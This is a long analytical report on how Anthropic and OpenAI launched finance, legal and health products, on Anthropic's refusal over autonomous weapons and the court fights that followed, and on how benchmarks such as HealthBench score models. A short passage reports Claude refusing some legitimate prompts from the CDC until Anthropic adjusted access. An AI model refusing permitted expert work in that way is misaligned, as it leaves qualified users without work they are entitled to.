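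In May 2026 Anthropic added ten ready-made agents for finance. According to its *Agents for financial services*, they can build pitchbooks (the presentations banks use to win clients), screen the identity files that banks keep to prevent money laundering, and close a company's books at the end of the month. InvestmentNews' *Anthropic rolls out financial services agents* reports that users must approve the work before it goes to a client or is filed. The 2025 announcement did not include this condition.

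That condition matters a good deal because even the top-ranked model lost more than a third of the marks on a finance benchmark. AdvancedAI's *Anthropic Deploys 10 AI Agents for Finance Teams* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.7 first on the Vals AI finance benchmark that month, at 64.37%. Even so, Nicholas Lin, who leads Anthropic's financial products, told Axios in *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026) that the company wants to cut deployment "from months to days". Banks presumably spend some of those months on their own testing. Axios adds that OpenAI released a competing set of finance tools alongside GPT-5.5.

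### Law

In early February 2026, Anthropic released its first legal product, a plugin for its Cowork assistant. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) describes it as a tool for in-house lawyers to review contracts. The news rattled investors in legal technology companies, according to LawNext (2026), and Anthropic followed the plugin with a much larger release in May.

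Anthropic's May release had twelve plugins for different kinds of legal work and more than twenty connections to software that lawyers use. *Claude for the legal industry* described plugins that draft briefs, check marketing claims, prepare for depositions and track deadlines. It excluded no uses and did not mention the review that Anthropic's usage policy requires for legal advice to clients, although one plugin, for university legal clinics, includes a queue for a supervisor's review.

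All the performance claims came from customers. Winston Weinberg, who runs the legal AI company Harvey, said that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90.9% on Harvey's own benchmark, the highest of any Claude model. Jay Madheswaran, who runs another company that builds on Claude, said his staff score every model on more than 24 legal measures, including invented quotations from cases, and that Claude always wins on the measures that matter. Invented quotations are the right kind of failure to look for, but Madheswaran gave no error rates, and a model that beats the others can still invent quotations often. Both men also sell products that depend on Claude.

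Along with its offering for lawyers, Anthropic announced that it had connected Claude to Courtroom5, a service for people who go to civil court without one. A tenant fighting an eviction can't easily tell whether a stated deadline is correct, and may lose the case by missing the real one. None of the evidence Anthropic presented came from people representing themselves. Offering them the tool may still be right, because many would otherwise have no help, but that argument needs its own test.

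Anthropic lawyer Mark Pike attributed the company's new legal tools to feedback from attorneys, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*. The article also reports that 20,000 people had signed up for a webinar on Claude for legal work.

### Anthropic's refusal over autonomous weapons

The best-documented refusal is in defence, where the stakes are even higher. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which also calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all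 lawful uses".

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave a different argument for each. Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not object to them in principle, and he had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable. He also said that the weapons would need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. This argument is mostly about fitness, and it would weaken as models improved.

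By contrast, Amodei's objection to surveillance would grow stronger as models improved. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he feared that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, which a more capable model would do better. He called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that no test result could resolve.

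Anthropic's two arguments overlapped more in private. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) summarises emails in which Amodei cited Claude's training and testing as the basis for both restrictions. One worry about surveillance was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which is a reliability problem.

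Amodei cited no test in his public statement, so outsiders cannot see how often Claude misidentifies a target, or how low that rate would have to be before Anthropic agreed to this use. His conclusion is plausible, because these models can be confidently wrong and no one could do much to undo an attack on the wrong target. But he asked the public to trust unpublished tests, much as OpenAI did over Health in ChatGPT.

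There is more reason to think Anthropic meant what it said, because a company risks almost nothing by issuing a disclaimer, while this refusal could have lost it a large contract and brought threats of worse. But the refusal also brought publicity, and the department accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. Anthropic could also have been sincere and still wrong about its model.

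### The government's position and the courts

The department's main argument was about authority. According to the court order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had not raised them and no supplier would hold a veto over the department. In an April post that appears in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, also wrote that control of operations belongs to the president and the department, not to a technology company.

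The department also argued that Anthropic had become a risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model after the department has installed it.

None of these arguments includes the claim that Claude can select targets reliably. The two sides disagreed about who should judge whether it is fit for the work, and the department's position has some merit. It runs its own evaluations before it approves a model, and it knows far more than Anthropic about weapons, though Anthropic knows more about how its models fail. Neither can assess fitness well without the other, and the joint research Amodei offered would have been one way to combine their knowledge.

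Amodei refused the department's terms on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August the California court set aside a supply-chain risk designation made under one procurement law, ruling that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

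On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a broader law, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, and that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the department considered essential. Judge Henderson dissented from the two-to-one decision, warning that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or risk being called a national security threat. If she is right, the ruling makes it riskier for any developer to tell the department that its model isn't ready.

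On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude is fit to control a weapon.

### Other refusals and delays

OpenAI also banned most medical uses of GPT-3 because it considered the model unfit for them, and it relaxed the ban as the models improved. Anthropic's usage policy bans some uses for similar reasons. According to the California court's order, users agree not to use Claude for specified applications for which it "has not been developed or is not ready".

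Restrictions can also be too strict for a competent user. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the standard commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Those refusals might have been sensible for an anonymous member of the public, but Anthropic worked with the CDC to allow uses that suited the agency's mission and expertise.

The late arrival of Health in ChatGPT is harder to interpret. OpenAI redesigned the product and had physicians test it during those months, so concern about quality may have delayed the release, but OpenAI has not said so. Companies seldom announce products they decide not to sell, so there may be many more refusals and delays than the public record contains.

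The main launches and refusals compare as follows.

| Date | Company and decision | Stated purpose or reason | Limits stated | Evidence cited | Missing from the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic launches Claude for Financial Services | Market analysis, research, investment decisions | None | Lead on a finance benchmark; 83% on Excel tasks; customers' figures | Benchmark score; details behind customers' figures |
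| January 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health | Understanding one's health and preparing for appointments | Not for diagnosis or treatment | Feedback from over 260 physicians; HealthBench | HealthBench score; standard for launch |
| January 2026 | Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare | "Medical purposes" for providers and insurers; help for individuals with their records | Disclaimers and referral to professionals | Two medical benchmarks; honesty tests | Any test with patients |
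| February 2026 | Anthropic refuses fully autonomous weapons | Current models are not reliable enough | Partly autonomous weapons acceptable | None in public; training and testing in private emails | Error rates; the standard a model would have to meet |
| February 2026 | Anthropic refuses mass domestic surveillance | Incompatible with democratic values | Lawful foreign intelligence acceptable | Gaps in privacy law | Not mainly a question of testing |
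| May 2026 | Anthropic launches its wider set of legal tools | Drafting, review and research for lawyers; help for people without one | None | 90.9% on a customer's benchmark; customers' praise | Rates of invented citations; any test with people who have no lawyer |
| July 2026 | OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT in the US | Understanding connected records in any conversation | Does not replace professional care | HealthBench Professional; physician testing before release | Results of the testing with connected records |

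## Usage figures and revenue as pressure to enter

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, it cited existing demand as one reason. In January 2026 it estimated, from conversations with identifying details removed, that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. By July, it put the figure at more than 300 million. Numbers like these give a company two reasons to enter a field. If it does nothing, many people will keep getting worse answers than they could, and many of them are customers a rival could win.

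### What the count measures

OpenAI counts people, not questions or decisions. Someone asking for a low-salt soup recipe may count the same as someone describing chest pain, and neither announcement gives a breakdown. The count also doesn't show whether people followed the advice or what they would have done without it.

The figure grew by about 30% in a little over six months. Much of that may come from ChatGPT's general growth, and little of it can come from the new health product, which only a small group had before 23 July. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by an investment research firm, puts ChatGPT at more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, which would mean roughly three in ten ask about health in a given week. OpenAI's count covers only health, so it doesn't show how many people ask about evictions or pensions.

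### Health questions outside the health section

The privacy safeguards that OpenAI promised in January applied only inside the separate health section. Nothing from conversations there carried over into ordinary chats, and if someone began a health conversation elsewhere, ChatGPT would suggest moving it into the section.

Yet people with access to the health section had more than 70% of their health conversations outside it. They had joined a waiting list for a health product, so the general public would probably have used the section even less. People without access could not use it at all.

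The 70% figure may overstate the problem, since some of those conversations were presumably about routine matters, such as OpenAI's own example of someone planning meals who wants ChatGPT to remember a food allergy. But a member of the product team told reporters that the separate section "really wasn't working" because people find it hard to separate their health from the rest of their lives, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. If so, serious questions will also come up in the middle of other conversations.

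OpenAI responded by attaching its protections to connected records instead of to the health section. By default, ChatGPT now asks before it uses these records, and OpenAI does not train on any conversation that uses them. The protections apply wherever the records come up, but they no longer cover results that a user types in by hand. If the woman with the thyroid condition types her TSH result into the chat, whether OpenAI may train on the conversation depends on her ordinary settings. In January, she could have kept the same number out of training by typing it inside the health section.

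Any safeguard that works only when people use a particular product has the same problem, whether it is a special disclaimer or a clinical test of that product alone. OpenAI kept European users out of ChatGPT Health in January, but they could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about a lump. In July a Florida man sued OpenAI over advice that he says delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism in 2025. Among other things, he asked the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. ChatGPT Health did not exist in 2025, so such an order would not have affected the conversation he complains of.

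Improvements to the underlying model reach all users, so OpenAI was right to test the model that free users get in its comparison with physicians, whatever the comparison's other limits.

### The argument from existing use

When a reporter asked about the Florida lawsuit at OpenAI's July briefing, Ashley Alexander, the company's vice president of health products, replied that "hundreds of millions of people are already going to the internet" for help with their health, and that AI can make the answers clearer. She added that not everyone has good or timely care. Earlier in the briefing, she had said that the average American doctor's appointment lasts under 15 minutes. In her view, treating chatbots as the sole explanation for people's medical decisions is an oversimplification that could keep a beneficial product from people who need it.

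The argument is that people already ask these questions, that they will keep asking whatever OpenAI sells, and that many have nothing better, so a product with more context and better training would do less harm than the one they use now. The claim that people already ask is well supported. It is also plausible that they will keep asking whatever OpenAI sells, since the usage count rose by some 70 million while hardly anyone had the new product.

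The third step lacks evidence, because the weekly count doesn't show what people would have done without ChatGPT. A woman who asks it about a rash instead of searching the web has probably lost little and may have gained a clearer answer. If she asks instead of going to a clinic she could have reached, she may have missed an examination.

Critics can reply that this reasoning treats demand as evidence of fitness. Most users can't check a medical answer, so a confident but mediocre model might attract nearly as many of them as a good one. Popularity is some evidence that people find the answers useful, since they would presumably leave if the answers were obviously silly, but patients can seldom spot the medical errors that matter most. OpenAI also partly created the demand when it decided to let ChatGPT answer health questions, and it later cited the resulting use as a reason to sell a health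 product.

Alexander cited accuracy as well as demand. She said that OpenAI's latest GPT-5 models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid recommending it needlessly 99% of the time. Both figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations. If they held in live use, and one in a thousand of the 300 million weekly users had an emergency, ChatGPT would correctly recommend emergency care to about 297,000 people and miss up to 3,000. It would also recommend it needlessly to about three million people.

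Whether that is a good result depends on what those people would have done without ChatGPT. If half of the 297,000 would have stayed at home, ChatGPT would be saving many lives. If nearly all of them would have gone anyway, and some of the 3,000 stayed at home because ChatGPT reassured them, it could be doing net harm. A usage figure can't show which is true, because higher usage increases the benefit and the harm in the same proportion.

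Needle exchanges rest on a similar argument. People will inject drugs anyway, so it is better that they use clean needles. But many doctors support the exchanges more because researchers measured whether they reduced infections than because of how many people inject drugs. OpenAI's argument could be just as good if it had similar evidence.

For now, existing use is a strong reason to improve the answers people already get and test them more rigorously, but a weaker reason to add features that invite people to rely on ChatGPT in new ways, such as letting it read their medical records. Those features might well make the advice safer, and OpenAI could check by comparing its answers to similar users with and without connected records.

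### What the work is worth

Anthropic, which filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, has given the fullest public account of an AI developer's finances. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so it deserves more trust than a launch announcement. Revenue for July to September was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo's report on the amended filing of 2 November (*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

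Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and according to Sacra they supplied 74% of revenue. Sacra also reports that 79% of revenue comes from payments for usage and the rest from subscriptions. It gives no split by industry, so how much hospitals, law firms or banks pay is unclear from these figures.

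Anthropic's future bills are better evidence of the pressure to expand. Rijo puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. According to Sacra's breakdown, $69.8 billion of that falls due within a year of 30 September, about what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. The commitments average roughly $116 billion a year over the following three and a quarter years. Anthropic had plenty of cash, and its listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. But that sum would not cover even one of those later years, so the company has to sell far more than it does now.

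Anthropic faces falling prices and warier buyers. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies realizing how much they spend on Claude, and cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 40% of nearly 1,000 companies reported AI cost savings below 10%. Coding tools have driven much of Anthropic's growth, and Sacra sees finance, law and healthcare administration as ways to reach beyond software development budgets.

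The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic would tell investors its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it could earn if it captured every possible sale, was more than $30 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, explains that the estimate is based on all the work AI models could do. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, told Nolan that this lets Anthropic count the value of the human labour it might replace, including legal and accounting work.

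Few people take the number literally. The analyst Fred Hickey called it nonsense and pointed out that the American economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat it as a kind of mission statement and make their own forecasts. The number is poor evidence of what legal or financial work is worth to Anthropic today.

Still, an estimate based on replaced labour conflicts with Anthropic's usage policy. It assumes that the model does the whole job, while the policy requires a qualified person to review legal, medical and financial advice before a client relies on it. If a lawyer has to spend 20 minutes checking a contract that she could have drafted in an hour, Claude has replaced at most two-thirds of her work. Every minute of careful review makes the product worth less to the buyer, so a company with large revenue targets will be tempted to let the review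 become cursory.

Companies also have a financial reason to be careful. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that Anthropic must keep its customers' trust in its accuracy, and that it must also win business customers quickly and embed itself so deeply in their work that leaving becomes almost impossible. These aims support each other at first, because customers won't embed a tool they distrust. Later the aims may conflict, because a hospital that can't easily leave has less power to punish a decline in quality.

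### What Anthropic told investors about risk

Anthropic's warnings that bear most directly on professional advice concern legal liability. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company told investors it could face claims for product liability, negligence and failure to warn over harm allegedly caused by its models' output. Anthropic also said the law has not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, which could affect how much it has to pay. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had demanded documents from Anthropic on matters including product safety. Anthropic's most quoted warning is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports along with a dispute with the Pentagon.

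The day after the filing became public, Anthropic announced new partners for Claude for Financial Advisors, a product it had launched in September with the broker Charles Schwab among its first partners. Anthropic says that investment recommendations and other regulated activities remain subject to human review. Expanding a product while disclosing its risks is not improper, and it is better than expanding without disclosing them. But the filing's warnings don't help an adviser decide whether to use the product, because companies write risk factors to cover everything that might go wrong and rarely say how likely any of it is.

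Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. That is a fair description of the filing, but companies write such filings under securities law to inform investors. A patient would learn more from a table of error rates than from another document of that length.

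Anthropic estimated in the filing that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, which indicates how much Anthropic could lose by cutting these customers off. The estimate doesn't measure dangerous use, because it includes breaches of commercial terms that may have nothing to do with unreviewed medical or legal advice.

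Anthropic's legal form gives it some room to accept that cost. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board. The directors can therefore turn down profitable business, but their duty to balance interests doesn't set an acceptable error rate for answers about tax.

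OpenAI's finances are harder to compare. It filed confidentially for a listing, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* valued the company at $852 billion. In October, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that the listing was expected in 2027. A company preparing to sell shares has an extra reason to publicise 300 million weekly health users, because investors value a large audience even before those users pay.

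### Rivals and timing

Anthropic's January health launch came four days after OpenAI's. That month OpenAI also bought Torch, a start-up that combines lab results, medication lists and recordings of doctor's visits.

Four days is too short to build a healthcare product, so Anthropic must have been working on its own well before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic timed its announcement for the JPMorgan conference, and OpenAI may have had the same week in mind. The timing is good evidence that the companies competed for attention, but much weaker evidence that either one cut its testing short.

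OpenAI's choice to begin with a waiting list could reflect either caution or worry about rivals. A careful company would start with a small group, but a company worried about rivals would also announce early for the publicity and open the product to everyone when it was ready, which in this case took until July. The purchase of Torch is slightly more informative. OpenAI bought a company built around combining health records before its first users could have taught it much about whether connected records improved the advice. Companies often invest on a guess, so the purchase wasn't necessarily unwise, but it suggests that OpenAI was already committed to the idea.

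Anthropic's contract-review plugin unsettled investors in legal technology in February, before anyone could have known much about how well it worked in practice. A fall in a rival's share price means that investors expect the rival to lose sales or cut prices. They could be right even if the new tool makes more mistakes than the rival's product, provided it is cheap enough.

Entering a market can also cost a developer revenue from existing customers. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on Anthropic's models to OpenAI after Claude for Legal entered its market, according to a *Forbes* report cited by Sacra. Anthropic presumably expected to earn more from lawyers directly than it would lose from customers like Spellbook. That commercial judgement could be correct whether or not Claude reviews contracts better than Spellbook does.

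### Telling pressure from need

Commercial pressure and sincere concern for users would often lead a company to do the same thing, such as offering health advice to hundreds of millions of people who want it. Distinguishing the two motives requires cases where they would lead to different decisions.

One such case is a group with great need and little money. OpenAI offers Health in ChatGPT on its free plan, which fits a concern for people who can't afford care. It also fits a plan to keep a large audience, and Sacra notes that OpenAI has begun testing advertisements on the free plan. OpenAI says that it doesn't use connected health records, or conversations that draw on them, to target advertising. OpenAI gives up some possible income by doing this, though it would be hard to persuade people to connect their records without such a promise. Anthropic's link with Courtroom5 also serves people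 who are unlikely to be its most profitable customers, but it was a small part of a launch aimed mainly at lawyers.

A costly delay is better evidence, especially if the company explains it. Almazora reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next major model for more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft, and warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue. This delay and Anthropic's refusal over autonomous weapons show that it will sometimes give up money for a stated principle, though neither case involved advice to patients or clients.

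The most convincing evidence would be a company publishing a standard before a launch, then postponing the launch because the model fell short. The next best would be internal records showing that staff who doubted a product's readiness could stop it. The public record of the health, legal and financial launches contains neither, so it can't show which motive prevailed.

A company's motive for offering a medical service matters less to patients than how well the service works. A company that wants only money might sell an excellent triage service to avoid lawsuits, and concerned doctors might still misjudge their own company's model. Commercial figures are most useful for showing where outsiders should ask for stronger evidence, because a developer that needs another $100 billion a year will find it easier to believe that its model is ready, even if its staff are honest.

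## Benchmarks for medical, legal and financial work

Most launch announcements cite at least one benchmark score, since a score is easy to produce and to compare with a rival's. A score's meaning depends on who chose the questions, who marks the answers and how the points are combined. OpenAI's HealthBench is the easiest to examine because OpenAI has published its questions, marking criteria and code.

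### How HealthBench scores an answer

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 invented conversations between a chatbot and a patient or clinician. Older medical benchmarks mostly used multiple-choice exam questions, and models were scoring close to 100% on them, according to Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. AI models generated some of the conversations, others came from people trying to make models fail, and OpenAI selected for difficulty. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the reply.

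Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, which is a list of criteria with points attached. There are 48,562 criteria in all, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward things a good reply should contain, and negative points penalise things it should not. A grading model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's original version, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is then:

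**score = points for all criteria met (positive and negative) ÷ total positive points available**

Suppose a man writes that his calf has been swollen and painful since a ten-hour flight, and asks which stretches would help. He may have a clot in a deep vein, which can travel to the lungs. One model replies that this could be a clot and he should have it examined today, asks whether he is short of breath, and suggests massaging the calf firmly in the meantime. Another just tells him to have a doctor examine the leg today. An invented rubric might score them like this:

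| Criterion | Points | Longer reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a possible blood clot | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| Tells him to seek care the same day | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Asks about breathlessness or chest pain | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Recommends massage before a doctor has ruled out a clot | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| **Total** | 27 available | 18 | 13 |
| **Score** | | 18 ÷ 27 = 0.67 | 13 ÷ 27 = 0.48 |

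The longer reply scores higher even though the massage it suggests could dislodge a clot. It might still be the better reply overall, because a man who hears the word "clot" is more likely to seek care. But under this formula, points for good advice can offset the penalty for dangerous advice, so a reply can get a respectable score and still contain dangerous advice.

The short reply could have won with different weights. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians set the weights without clearly explaining why one criterion ranks above another or tying the weights to the medical evidence. HealthBench also has more criteria for completeness (39%) than for accuracy (33%), which probably favours long replies.

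A reply can score below zero. If a model told the man in plain words that he had a strain and should massage it, the reply would get 3 − 9 = −6 points, or a score of −0.22. The Inspect Evals page *HealthBench*, part of an open collection of AI tests backed by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes including negative scores in the average, then raising the average to zero if it is negative. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes raising each negative score to zero before averaging. For two replies that scored 0.67 and −0.22, the first method gives an average of 0.22 and the second gives 0.33.

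Ravichandran and colleagues work for Synduct, which develops a clinical assistant called DR. INFO. They report that it scored 0.68 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, against a published 0.46 for GPT-5. If they scored it as they describe, some of that lead may come from the way they calculated the score.

### The grader and the results

OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians' grades about as well as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That is a reasonable standard, but the physicians graded only 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share. It is less certain how well GPT-4.1 applies criteria specific to one conversation. These made up about 85% of the criteria used in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench's rubrics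 to the AI summaries in Google's search results.

HealthBench scores also vary with the test setup. Inspect Evals used a cheaper grader and 250 of the conversations, and scored OpenAI's o3 model at 0.505, against 0.60 in OpenAI's paper. On HealthBench Hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 with Inspect Evals and 0.02 in the paper. These gaps are too large to be chance, though Inspect Evals did not isolate the cause. When a company compares its own score with one from another setup, the difference may therefore come from the setups rather than the models.

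Scores rose quickly at first, from 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 0.672 for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, as OpenAI later reported. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored only 0.13. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally answer patients in long chat messages, and a doctor who wrote two correct sentences would miss many of the points, as the short reply above did. Physicians who could draw on replies from the April 2025 models scored 0.48, while the models alone scored 0.49, so by this measure the physicians did not improve on the models' replies.

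An average score can hide a terrible reply, so OpenAI also asked each model the same question up to 16 times and looked at the lowest score. TechRound reports that the worst reply could score a third below the average, which would be about 0.40 for a model that averages 0.60. A patient normally sees only one reply and cannot tell how it compares with others the model might have given.

HealthBench is now much less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) reran it on eight current models, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the small open model Qwen3.8 27B, and dropped it from its index of medical benchmarks because the scores were too close together, with a standard deviation of no more than four points. The index treats a benchmark as saturated when three models score 85 or above. HealthBench did not meet that separate test, so the models still had points left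 to gain. They may be about equally good at HealthBench's conversations, or the remaining points may depend on details that physicians would dispute.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations with physicians. The tasks cover consultations, documentation and medical research. About a third come from physicians who were trying to find weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, according to Becker's (*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). The scoring also adjusts for length, so a model gains less by listing everything that might be relevant.

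OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement, gave these scores:

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company corrected the model's HealthBench values on 22 September, so the launch figure may not be final. Physicians' own replies scored 43.7%, according to *MDIA*.

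A score of 63.4% is the average share of available points earned, after penalties, on a set that OpenAI made harder than ordinary work. It is not the percentage of replies that were correct. The model could be right far more often than that on routine questions, but some of the lost points could come from errors that would injure someone.

### Law and finance

Harvey, the legal AI company whose benchmark Anthropic cited at its May launch, built BigLaw Bench from the kinds of work that lawyers at large firms bill for. Like HealthBench, it uses a rubric that awards points for what the work needs and deducts them for errors such as invented facts. Harvey describes the score as the share of a lawyer-quality piece of work that the model completed.

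Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90.9% on Harvey's benchmark, but a score that high doesn't mean the work is nearly finished. If a rubric gave a tenth of its points to the deadline for filing a claim, a memo could get the deadline wrong and still score 90%, though a partner would not consider it 90% right. OpenAI cited a newer test of legal assignments that also carries Harvey's name, Harvey LAB-AA, when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. OpenAI said the model set new highs on professional, scientific and legal benchmarks, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

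The Finance Agent benchmark from Vals AI has questions a junior analyst might get, such as how a company's operating margin changed over three years and why. The original 2025 version had 537 of them. The model can search the web and companies' filings with the US securities regulator, and has to find the figures before it can calculate anything. Another model then marks the answer against an expert's checklist. When the benchmark came out, the best model got fewer than half the questions right. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.37%.

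Many of these questions have answers that can be looked up in a filing, which makes the finance score easier to interpret than a rubric score for medical advice. Because the questions are about companies, a good result is some evidence that a model can help an analyst, but very little evidence that it can give personal financial advice, such as whether to cash in a late spouse's pension.

### GDPval and the choice of occupations

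OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it considered occupations in which at least 60% of the work, weighted by importance and frequency, is digital, and chose those with the highest total wages. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and financial analysts, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

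Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from their own work. A typical task takes an expert seven hours and comes with reference files. OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for its main results. Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

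In the 2025 GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to Fortune (2025). When OpenAI launched its healthcare products the following month, it said that GPT-5.2 had beaten human baselines on GDPval in every medical role measured (HIT Consultant, 2026). OpenAI's September tables for GPT-6 Astra omit GDPval but include Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, on which the model scored 59.3%. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 5.2 points higher.

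OpenAI chose occupations by their total wages, which makes sense for estimating AI's economic effect but is a poor guide to where mistakes do the most harm. Genetic counsellors, for example, are too few to qualify, however serious their errors might be, and the method leaves out a tenant defending himself in court because he earns no wages for it.

A win rate also doesn't show how serious a model's errors were in the tasks it lost. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and prompting it to check its work and layout raised its win rate by five percentage points. Clients care about how a document looks, so this was a real improvement, but it may not have reduced the number of dangerous errors. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so small differences in win rate are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

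### Average scores and consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that usually answer easy questions correctly do so every time. The benchmark, which Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Questions in a family differ in details such as names or layout but require the same skill at the same difficulty.

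The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. The single-try score is the share of attempts that were correct. The strictest score is the probability that a model answers each of the four questions in a family correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row.

The single-try score and the consistency score can differ widely. Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family of questions. Its single-try score is 23 ÷ 24, or 96%. For the question it once got wrong, four attempts picked at random from the six will exclude the mistake only a third of the time, so the family's consistency score is 33%.

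| Model | Single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
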